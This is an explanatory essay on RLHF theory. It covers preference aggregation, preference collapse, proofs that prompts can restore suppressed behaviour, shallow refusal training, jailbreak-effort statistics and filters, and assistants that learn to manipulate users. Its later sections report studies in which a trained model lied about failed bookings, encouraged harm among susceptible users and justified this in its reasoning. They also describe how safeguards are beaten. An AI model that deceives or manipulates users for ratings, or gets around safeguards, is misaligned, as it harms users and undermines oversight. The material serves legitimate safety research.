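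The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give every answer any score. If some answers in the pool are more common than others, the Borda count becomes an average weighted by how common each answer is. Suppose the pool holds five samples each of A and B and one refusal, and A comes first by a small margin. Adding a second refusal, worded slightly differently, puts B first, although no rater has changed their mind. Language models often produce such near-duplicates, and Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many similar ones in the pool. The developer still has to decide which answers count as similar.

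Small choices in data processing also matter. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. In the example, this would put A first.

Raters can also gain by misreporting. If the 55 pretended to prefer C to B, the totals would be 110 for A, 100 for C and 90 for B, and A would win. A paid rater who sees two answers at a time and knows little about other raters would struggle to do this deliberately, but a group of users could do it more easily by agreeing to vote down one kind of answer.

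### When the compromise is a good one

B is nobody's last choice, which is a fair reason to prefer it on a question of values. If a 55% majority values A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other 45% value B at 1 and A at 0, then the average value is 0.945 for B and 0.55 for A.

The same votes could come from a group in which the majority values B at only 0.1 and the minority values A at 0.8. A then averages 0.91 and B about 0.5. The comparisons show which option each person prefers, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when the differences between raters are hidden, no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

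B's win is also a mistake if the question has a known answer and A gives it. An answer that treats a settled question as open may offend fewer raters, but wide acceptance is not evidence that it is right. Halpern and colleagues mention the related criticism that the Borda count favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm to minorities with a college admissions assistant. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including this information lowers an answer's value by 0.05 for each of them and raises it by 1 for each of the 20% of users who need it. Average value rises by 0.16, but 80% of users prefer the answer without it. The rater's income is an example of what the paper calls hidden context,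 which is anything that influences a choice but isn't an input to the reward model.

The Borda count matches average value if the variation in how people value an answer has the same distribution for every answer and is independent across answers. Honest mistakes might vary this way. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats all disagreement as departure from one ideal judge. In its model, adding more sources of feedback reduces regret until the sources' persistent departures from the ideal dominate. Treating disagreement this way is sensible when raters are checking arithmetic, but it assumes away the problem when they hold different values.

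Hidden context can also come from the developer's instructions. For the HH-RLHF data, Anthropic asked some raters to judge which answer was more helpful and others to judge which was more harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on manipulative prompts, each with one safe answer and one harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher in 4% of pairs, compared with 25% for a model trained on both sets.

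They then trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one. Ranking answers by the average of the range favoured the harmful answer 32% of the time, and ranking them by the bottom of the range cut this to 13%. Accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%. This method can flag disagreement even when nobody recorded its cause, but it doesn't settle whose preferences should prevail.

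### Fairness conditions that fitting can break

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, judges voting rules by conditions they ought to meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's choices form a ranking that the reward model can represent, the rewards follow that ranking.

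The example above meets the first condition, because everyone prefers B to C and B scores higher, but it breaks the second, because the majority's ranking is A, B, C. A reward model that can give each answer any score always meets the first condition, but a real one has to use a limited set of features. Ge and colleagues prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, fitting it with Bradley–Terry or any similar convex loss can break both conditions. This holds even if the developer knows every rater's full ranking and each rater's preferences also follow a weighted sum of those features.

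A version of their construction shows why. Suppose three answers score (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0) for detail and warmth. Two-thirds of raters like both qualities equally. The rest dislike detail and don't care about warmth, so they rank the answers in the opposite order. The best-fitting rewards for the three answers are evenly spaced. The detail scores are also evenly spaced but the warmth scores aren't, so the fit gives detail a weight of about 0.47 and warmth a weight of zero.

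Both groups slightly prefer a variant of the third answer with 0.01 less detail and 0.02 more warmth, but its reward is about 0.005 lower. Ge and colleagues give all three answers near-copies like this one, so that including them in the data hardly changes the weights. The large, disputed differences between answers determine the fit, and the small difference everyone agrees on has little influence. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out a wrong value in the published proof, but it is easy to correct.

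The damage in this construction is slight, since at β = 0.1 a reward gap of 0.005 changes the odds between two answers by only about 5%. Complete agreement is also rare when there are many raters. The result matters more as a warning that even when all raters agree, the reward may not reflect their preference.

A more flexible reward model does not necessarily prevent the unanimity failure. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show that it also occurs with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and with small neural networks with bounded weights. They also prove that better data can help. Under suitable assumptions, a weighted-sum reward respects unanimity if the differences between compared answers point in all directions equally often and are equally large, although majority consistency can still fail.

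Other rules meet both conditions. Ge and colleagues rank answers by how many head-to-head votes they win, skip any placement that the features can't represent, and never contradict a unanimous preference. Nasipuri and colleagues allow each answer a small departure from the weighted sum and look for the smallest total departure that satisfies the conditions. A reward model can't apply these individual corrections to new answers, so they also tested the weighted sum alone on real preferences from a deliberation dataset. It still broke the conditions, but 16% less often than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

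### How much average welfare can fall

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far a method can fall short of the best average value. In their model, each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by a number k. This number measures how sharply choices respond to value. (The paper calls it β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) At k = 5, a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. A method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method obtains, in the worst case. The bounds use the quantity

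D = (k/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵏ) / (1 − e⁻ᵏ)

| Method | Worst-case distortion | At k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person, many answers | at least D | at least 2.5 |
| Nash learning, with or without a KL limit | D | 2.5 |
| RLHF without a KL limit | at most D², and at least about k when k is large | at most 6.4 |
| RLHF with a KL limit | can grow exponentially with k | – |

Even the best method may obtain only about 40% of the achievable value. Suppose k is 5, and a fifth of people value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and the others at 0.1. The first group chooses A almost every time, but the second chooses against it only 62% of the time, so every comparison splits about 50–50. A is worth 0.20 on average and the others 0.08, but the votes don't distinguish A from the rest.

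RLHF does worse under a limit on KL divergence from the base policy because it may learn its rewards from comparisons irrelevant to the final choice. In the proof, most comparisons involve a popular answer, C, that the base policy almost never gives. The KL limit puts C out of reach, which leaves A and B. Most people get a little value from A and none from B, but a tiny minority loves B. That minority makes B beat C slightly more often than A does, so B gets the higher reward and the trained policy picks it, even though A is worth far more on average.

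This case arises only when the compared answers differ greatly from the base policy's. That can happen when developers reuse comparisons of other models' answers, as in the OLMo 3 data. When the comparisons come from the base policy itself, Gölz and colleagues have proved only that the distortion can reach about k. All the bounds assume unlimited comparisons and treat each prompt separately, so they leave out the errors a reward model makes when it has to generalise.

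Collecting slightly more data from each rater could avoid some of this loss. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which, under certain assumptions about raters' preferences, two comparisons per person instead of one are enough to identify the different types of rater. A developer could then choose openly between maximising the average and protecting the people who would do worst.

### An answer that most raters wouldn't vote to replace

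Nash learning, the method with the best guarantee in the table, does not use a single score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced it as a game between two policies. Each policy produces an answer, and its payoff is the probability that a rater prefers its answer to the other policy's. The method looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against every rival. With a KL penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium.

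In the political example, Nash learning always gives answer A, because 55% of raters prefer A to either alternative. The other 45% get the answer they like least. Nash learning would also leave out the Pell Grant. It protects against the worst losses in Gölz and colleagues' model, but it serves minorities no better than RLHF does when a stable majority exists.

Nash learning differs more from maximizing a single reward when no answer beats every other by majority vote. Suppose three equal groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Whichever answer the assistant gives, most raters prefer a particular alternative. Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) connects this to maximal lotteries, an older voting rule, and shows that the result still holds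 if indifferent raters pick at random.

The practical drawback of Nash learning is that the policy has to be trained against versions of itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists Nash learning among several alternatives that make the aggregation rule more explicit, and cautions that some of the links to voting theory are not yet settled practice.

### From a divided opinion to one answer

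Once a reward model has combined the votes, optimisation can remove what remains of the disagreement. Suppose a prompt has two answers that the base policy gives equally often, and a share p of raters prefers the first. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)). Putting this into the KL solution gives

odds of the first answer = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive this result and report that published values of β usually lie between 0.01 and 0.1. The trained policy then gives the majority's answer this often:

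| Raters who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this preference collapse. It can happen without any error in the reward model, which here represents the split exactly.

Whether collapse is bad depends on why raters disagree. If 20% of raters misread a sum, the assistant should not give the wrong total to one user in five. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, much of it probably noise. Matching the population's proportions also doesn't help an individual who happens to receive a view they reject. Collapse is most clearly a loss for stories, names and ideas, where users want variety, and for hard problems, where several different attempts are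 more likely to succeed than the same attempt repeated.

Slocum and colleagues separate two effects of the KL penalty, keeping the policy close to the base model and keeping its answers varied. With a separate weight for variety, a developer can make the odds of each answer match the raters' split. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model this way, its answers became more varied, and quality fell less than it did with a higher sampling temperature, the usual way to make a model's choices more random. Matching the split fully lowered quality too much, and an intermediate setting worked best.

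The collapse would be faster if raters preferred typical text. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the base policy gives one twice as often as the other, and raters pick this more familiar answer 51.7% of the time. The KL solution raises the familiar answer's share from 67% to 80% at β = 0.1, and to 99.95% at β = 0.01.

### Do current models give everyone the same answer?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 language models open-ended questions and measured how similar the answers were. When one model answered the same prompt 50 times, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to unrelated prompts score 0.1 to 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, and two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

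Answers to unrelated prompts are an easy comparison, though. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20 to 32% of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas also score above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some uniformity remains after accounting for the shared prompt.

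Their count of metaphors is easier to interpret than a similarity score. They asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Time drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried. Neither study asked people the same question, so nobody knows how often human writers would have chosen a river. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, which suggests the models can still produce the alternatives.

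Neither study shows that preference training caused the uniformity. The models share much of their pretraining data, and some may have been trained on each other's output. The collapse formula describes a plausible mechanism, but testing it would require comparing copies of one model trained with different values of β.

Readers also can't tell from uniform answers whose views they express. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models with US opinion polls and found that some models trained on human feedback leaned left, though those models are several generations old. In theory, an unrepresentative group of raters could produce such a tilt. If 45% of the public prefers an answer but 60% of the raters do, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives that answer 98% of the time. The choice of raters and prompts seems to matter, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that some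 preference datasets, but not others, reward unwarranted agreement.

Reward models are also less reliable where people disagree. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each item and found that reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well on answers the raters disagreed about, even when the answers were of similar overall quality.

### Principles, personalisation and pluralism in products

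Written principles replace many raters' unstated values with a text that anyone can read and criticise, but they don't remove the need to combine preferences. Someone still has to choose the principles and decide what happens when they conflict, as Halpern and colleagues point out. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter, which makes the unanimity result more relevant because three principles will agree far more often than a thousand raters. Even when all three agree, a fitted reward could favour an answer that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful than another. Whether this happens with Claude's constitution is unknown, because Anthropic has not explained how the constitution affects the reward.

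Personalisation instead makes the hidden context visible. If the admissions assistant has students' income details, it can mention the Pell Grant only to those with low incomes. The reward model will support this only if its training comparisons included such details about the user. Personalisation also makes it easier to tell people what they want to hear, so it helps with differences in need or taste more than with disputes about facts.

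Some assistants now offer variety within a single answer. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test, 132 of the 750 responses offered several metaphors to choose from, and most of those responses came from five of the 15 models. When a response gave only one metaphor, it was a river 85% of the time. A list of options lets users apply their own preferences, which is an improvement for creative requests, but it isn't evidence that training has become more pluralistic.

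## Why can prompts bring back behaviour that training suppressed?

Changing the prompt can bring back varied answers that a model rarely gives by default, as well as harmful answers that developers trained it not to give. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, if training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt will make it likely again.

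RLHF with a KL penalty never completely removes a behaviour. If harmful answers score one point below the rest and the penalty weight β is 0.2, the optimal policy divides their odds by about 150, so harmful answers fall from 1% of all answers to about one in 15,000.

### The prompt as evidence

Wolf and colleagues treat a model as a weighted mixture of two probability distributions over text, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved. The ill-behaved distribution starts with a small weight, and the prompt shifts the weights by Bayes' rule. If a sentence in the prompt is twice as likely under the ill-behaved distribution as under the well-behaved one, it doubles the odds that the model will continue as the ill-behaved distribution would.

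Suppose the weight starts at one in 10,000 and each piece of text in the prompt doubles the odds. The weight reaches 9% after 10 pieces, passes one half at the 14th and reaches 99% after 20. If it started at one in 100 million, it would pass one half at the 27th piece. Making the behaviour 10,000 times rarer therefore only about doubles the length of prompt needed.

The theorem gives a sufficient length:

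number of sentences = (log(1/weight) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / distinguishability

Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and 1. A prompt of this length brings the model's average score to within ε of the ill-behaved component's upper limit. Distinguishability is the smallest KL divergence per sentence between the two components, measured on text from the ill-behaved one. In the example it is log 2, about 0.69 nats, so the formula gives a prompt length of about 19 pieces for ε = 0.1.

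Under some further assumptions, several common defences make the required prompt longer but don't rule it out. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour increases the required length in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the user has to supply more text. Best-of-N adds only log N to the formula's numerator, even with a perfect judge of behaviour. In the example, choosing the best of 1,000 answers adds about 10 pieces to the prompt.

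Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Nobody knows how to extract a model's components, so they used a copy trained to show a negative trait, such as disagreeableness, as a stand-in for the ill-behaved component. The chat model's behaviour shifted towards the stand-in's after about three sentences of evidence, close to the theoretical prediction. A standard system prompt delayed the shift by about one sentence. But making a model disagreeable is much less serious than getting dangerous technical help from it, and developers guard more carefully against the latter.

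Wolf and colleagues also estimated that distinguishability was about five times higher in the chat model than in the model before RLHF. If that is right, RLHF could make a behaviour rarer but easier to bring back, though they offer this only as a conjecture. Cutting the behaviour's weight from 1% to 0.01% doubles the prompt length needed to raise that weight above one half. If distinguishability also rose fivefold, the length needed would fall to two-fifths of what it was originally.

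### Which assumptions may fail?

Any distribution over text can be split into two components, and Bayes' rule then holds exactly. The much stronger assumption is that the ill-behaved component stays ill-behaved after every prompt and remains distinguishable from the other however long the text becomes.

Suppose an assistant produces a bad sentence once in 10,000, at random, whatever came before. The behaviour has a positive probability, but no prompt makes it more common. The theorem doesn't apply, because no part of the mixture keeps behaving badly. Prompts can only bring back behaviour that some part of the mixture produces consistently, as a character would.

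A model could also learn to become more cautious as signs of bad intent build up in the text. If it reliably refused whenever this happened, it would contain no component that met the theorem's conditions. Assuming that such a component exists is therefore close to assuming the theorem's conclusion, and only experiments can show whether real models contain one. Those experiments are difficult because ordinary samples seldom include the inputs that matter, which is also why rare answers cause an error-regret mismatch.

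The theorem also assumes that the model's weights are fixed and that the prompt can be as long as necessary. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could help in theory. But if three sentences are enough to bring back the suppressed behaviour, any practical limit would still allow such prompts.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that something like an ill-behaved component survived training. They compared chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, each with about 7 billion parameters, with the corresponding base models on the text of harmful answers. The KL divergence between the chat and base models' next-token predictions was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the chat models predicted much as the base models did.

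On a benchmark of harmful requests, the chat models opened with a stock refusal phrase about 96% of the time. When Qi and colleagues began the base models' answers with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2% for Llama and from 85% to 1% for Gemma. A few words could thus make a model without safety training look safe. Conversely, the chat models often continued an answer that had already begun harmfully. In Bayesian terms, the opening of an answer can be evidence that outweighs everything else.

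Qi and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training examples in which an answer starts to help with a harmful request and then refuses. People who write example answers have no natural reason to write one like that. Reinforcement learning rarely supplies them either, because it scores the model's own answers, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

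### Why the training objective has this effect

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives the effect from an objective that adds a KL penalty to the expected harm of an answer. At each position, the training pressure on the model depends on how much the next word affects the expected harm of the finished answer. Where the next word makes no difference to that harm, training exerts no pressure.

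For example, suppose a model begins to help with a harmful request 20% of the time. Answers that begin this way are harmful 95% of the time, and other answers never are. The opening then accounts for 94% of the variance in harm, and the later words account for the other 6%. Young proves that the training pressure at any position is at most proportional to the square root of the variance that position accounts for.

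Young's theorem is better evidence that safety training favours the opening of an answer than that it can never reach further. Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep safety training, however good the optimisation, but this is too strong for real models. The training pressure at a given point in an answer is exactly zero only if no possible continuation could change how harmful the answer is, and an answer can begin by agreeing and then refuse.

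Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a different reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can predict much of the rest, so it learns little from the later words. Their proof covers fine-tuning on example answers and direct preference optimisation, and it assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each next word. In two Llama models, the probability of the next word rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around one half, which supports a weaker version of the argument.

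*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues more broadly that early words receive stronger training signals because they influence everything after them. This would be true of any text a model learns, so it doesn't explain why safety training in particular is shallow.

### Does newer training go deeper?

Qi and colleagues' remedy was to train on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Lyu and colleagues extended this to harmful text at any point in the answer. They gave a Llama 2 chat model each kind of training, then measured how often it went on to produce harmful content after 25 to 100 tokens of harmful text:

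| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text later in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Recovering from a harmful start | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovering at any point | 7–21% | 3–6% |

Training the model to recover helped a great deal, but it worked best in the situations the model had practised.

Young proposes rewarding recovery at every position, which raises its log-odds by a fixed amount. If a base model would recover 1% of the time, adding 5 to the log-odds raises the probability to 60% and adds about 2.1 nats of KL divergence at that position. Adding this much divergence at many positions could make the model less capable. Young also points out that refusing halfway through an answer can be worse than finishing it with proper context.

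Presenting the training examples in stages may also help. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), staged preference training suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total as standard direct preference optimisation, across three models. The gain was almost as large between the 20th and 100th tokens. Direct preference optimisation lowers the probability of the whole rejected answer, so it can affect later words that reinforcement learning on the model's own answers would seldom reach.

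Training can act on the reasoning of models that reason before they answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to assess the user's intent and commit to a decision before it replies, so that training affects the whole deliberation. Training also made the reply itself more resistant, but overwriting the decision still changed how safe the reply was, so safety still depended heavily on that one step.

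The same work describes safety training in current models as shallow, but the evidence it cites is Qi and colleagues' results from 2024. Developers of the leading assistants may have adopted deeper methods since then. Tests of their products can show how well the safeguards hold, but not how deep the training goes.

### How much effort does it take to defeat current safeguards?

A jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for many different requests. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government announcement. The experts still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

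The increase was about 40-fold, but AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* bases this figure on two models released six months apart and on certain kinds of malicious request. Protection against other harmful requests can be much weaker. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones.

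For FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared four leading assistants in July 2026. They tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled with expert guidance, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

| Assistant | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert guidance | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
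|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit, based on a test that found nothing. The test also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, so a determined expert might do better. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that had produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

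These results don't show steady progress across the industry. The previous Claude and GPT models had also withstood every attack in the test, so the test can't show whether their successors are stronger. Grok 4.5 no longer had the biology weaknesses that experts had found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many weaknesses in the other areas.

A month earlier, a researcher had also got past Claude Fable 5's filters within two days, according to Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026). AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reported that the US government restricted access to the model that month over a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the problem was fixed, so FAR.AI tested a repaired system.

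None of this contradicts Wolf and colleagues' theorem, which concerns only how long a prompt must be. A short prompt can still take a lot of work to find.

### What do filters and monitoring change?

Commercial assistants usually have other safeguards around the model, but the theorem describes only the model itself. It therefore applies equally to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which differ only in their safeguards, even though an attacker would face two very different systems.

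Best-of-N has to return one of its N answers even if all of them are harmful, but a filter can block them all. A perfect filter would reduce the probability of a harmful answer to zero, so no prompt could bring the behaviour back.

Real filters make mistakes, and attackers can try again. Suppose a prompt makes the model give a harmful answer 90% of the time and the filter misses 1% of those answers. A single attempt then has a 0.9% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 60%. If monitoring leads the company to close the account after 10 attempts, that chance falls to about 9%. This assumes the filter's misses are independent. If one style of answer always gets through, an attacker who finds it can keep using it.

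The prompts in Wolf and colleagues' proof might be fairly easy to detect. By the 14th piece of text in the example, the prompt is 16,384 times as likely under the ill-behaved component as under the other, and a filter could use that difference to flag it. The theorem doesn't establish whether other prompts could influence the model without being flagged.

A filter can also use the model's internal state. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that, even deep into a harmful answer, this state could still reveal that the answer was harmful, and that the signal grew clearer as the answer went on. The signal was much clearer at a marker that normally opens the assistant's turn than in the words of the answer. A model may therefore hold usable information about harm even while it continues a harmful answer.

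Evidence from products suggests that these extra layers help. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks* attributes the gains in robustness to companies' effort and investment, including separate classifiers and additional training, rather than to more capable models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) likewise attributes the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Neither source measures how much each layer contributes, so some of the improvement may come from the model's own training.

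The theorem also assumes a fixed model, whereas developers can repair a system after someone jailbreaks it. AISI reports that its joint testing with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, and that it helped fix critical ones. Repairs limit how long a known jailbreak works, but they may come too late if a single success can cause serious harm.

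*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) describes a decline in oversight. This decline matters more for monitors that read an agent's reasoning than for filters that check requests and finished answers. But those filters may miss harm that an agent causes through a series of actions that are each ordinary on their own.

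## Can an assistant earn better ratings by changing its users?

A series of ordinary replies can also change a user's preferences. Most RLHF theory excludes this possibility by assuming that preferences are fixed, because "the best policy" is otherwise ambiguous. The assumption does little harm when a paid rater compares two answers to a stranger's question, but it is harder to defend when someone talks to the same assistant every day for a year and their reactions are used to train it.

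### When the standard can move

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single reward function with one for each "cognitive state" a person can be in. A cognitive state covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects the person's judgement, and the assistant's actions can change it from one step to the next. The assistant influences a person if their states develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person.

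Suppose a student gets help with an essay every week and rates each reply out of 10. The student starts with high standards, but a reply saying that their essays are already good enough permanently lowers those standards.

| Reply | Rating by exacting standards | Rating by relaxed standards |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed criticism | 6 | 6 |
| Praise | 4 | 9 |
| "Already good enough" | 2 | 9 |

An assistant that always criticises a student's work earns 6 rating points a week. One that starts by telling the student the work is "already good enough" earns 2 points in the first week and then 9 a week for praise. It is one point behind after two weeks and two points ahead after three. Over ten weeks the student sincerely gives it 83 points, against 60 for the critical assistant, although its replies were worth only 38 by the student's original standards.

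A KL penalty gives less protection as the relationship gets longer, because the reward for changing the assistant's behaviour grows every week while the penalty stays the same. Suppose the base policy follows the second plan with one student in 10,000 and otherwise criticises. At β = 1, the optimal policy follows the second plan 0.07% of the time if training counts three weeks of ratings, 23% if it counts five and 86% if it counts six.

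Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person who has two possible standards and can switch from the first to the second but not back. If the best long-run average rating is higher after the switch than without it, influencing the person becomes optimal once the horizon, the period over which training adds up rewards, is long enough. This is because the assistant loses only a limited number of points in reaching the switch, while its advantage afterwards keeps accumulating.

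Shortening the horizon removes this incentive but can create others, such as an incentive to use clickbait. Clickbait attracts attention at first but erodes trust over time, so a system has a reason to avoid it only if it counts later reactions. Carroll and colleagues mention that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

### Whose judgement should count?

If a person's standards change, a developer has to decide which of them should judge the assistant. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a case where each goes wrong:

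| Judge each action by | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's initial standards | Holds people to views they would have outgrown |
| Their standards at the time | Rewards shifting the standards if later ratings repay the cost |
| Their final standards | Ignores every objection they had before the shift |
| Their immediate reaction only | Permits clickbait and limits what the assistant can do |
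| The standards they would have had without the assistant | Gives up on helping them develop better ones |
| Their standards at the time, with any influence on them forbidden | May leave the assistant almost nothing to do |
| One standard chosen in advance as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every standard they could come to hold, each of which must prefer the assistant to no assistant | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

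Judging by final standards is the most permissive objective. In the essay example, the relaxed student looks back on "already good enough" and gives it a 9, so influence raises the rating in the first week. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this objective, because raters compare answers after reading them. By then, an answer may already have won them over with flattery or false authority.

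Judging an assistant by a person's initial standards can also push them into a life they will hate, even though it looks safer. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial wish steers him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes. Updating the reward model from time to time may not help, because someone whose standards have already shifted may ask for more of the same.

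The last objective in the table is usually too cautious, but it can also be too lax. If having no assistant is worth 0 to the student by either standard, an assistant that only praises would qualify, because even the exacting student rates praise at 4.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that someone has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable. Better data would not remove the need for that judgment, because the analysis already assumes that the developer knows every reward function and how people move between them. The same mathematics could also describe a student who hates criticism at first and learns to value it. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that such judgments are possible, since people help one another without a settled theory of changing preferences.

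### Training on users who can be led

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns when some users reward bad behaviour. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the model on the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones, then repeated the process with the new model.

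They built four kinds of conversation, and the model learned to game the ratings in all of them:

- In therapy-style chats, it encouraged people who wanted to drink, steal or become violent.
- When a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, it claimed to have made the booking or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure about a risky choice, such as skipping medication, it left out the dangers and made them more likely to go ahead.
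- On political questions, it agreed with extreme views.

In the therapy chats, the researchers then made only some users susceptible. These users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. The others were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating the rest properly.

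Such a small share is enough because the model can treat the two groups differently. Suppose susceptible users rate a harmful reply 3 points higher than a good one, and everyone else rates it 5 points lower. If the model can't tell users apart, the harmful reply gets a higher average rating only when more than 62.5% of them are susceptible. But if some phrase is 100 times as common among susceptible users, a message containing it has a 67% chance of coming from one of them, even if only 2% of users are susceptible. That is high enough for the harmful reply to get a higher average rating whenever the phrase appears.

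The model can identify susceptible users from cues unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, it learned to target users who liked red when that was the only difference between the groups' profiles. When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to rely on their replies, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

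### Fixes that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training. This had little effect on harm in the therapy chats, even when safety data made up 75% of the total, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each training round, which often reduced the harm. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer people away from making them, which is harder to detect.

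Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original because the test questions contained none of the cues that triggered the behaviour. The model's written reasoning was not much more useful for detecting it, because the model nearly always justified harmful advice there as for the user's own good.

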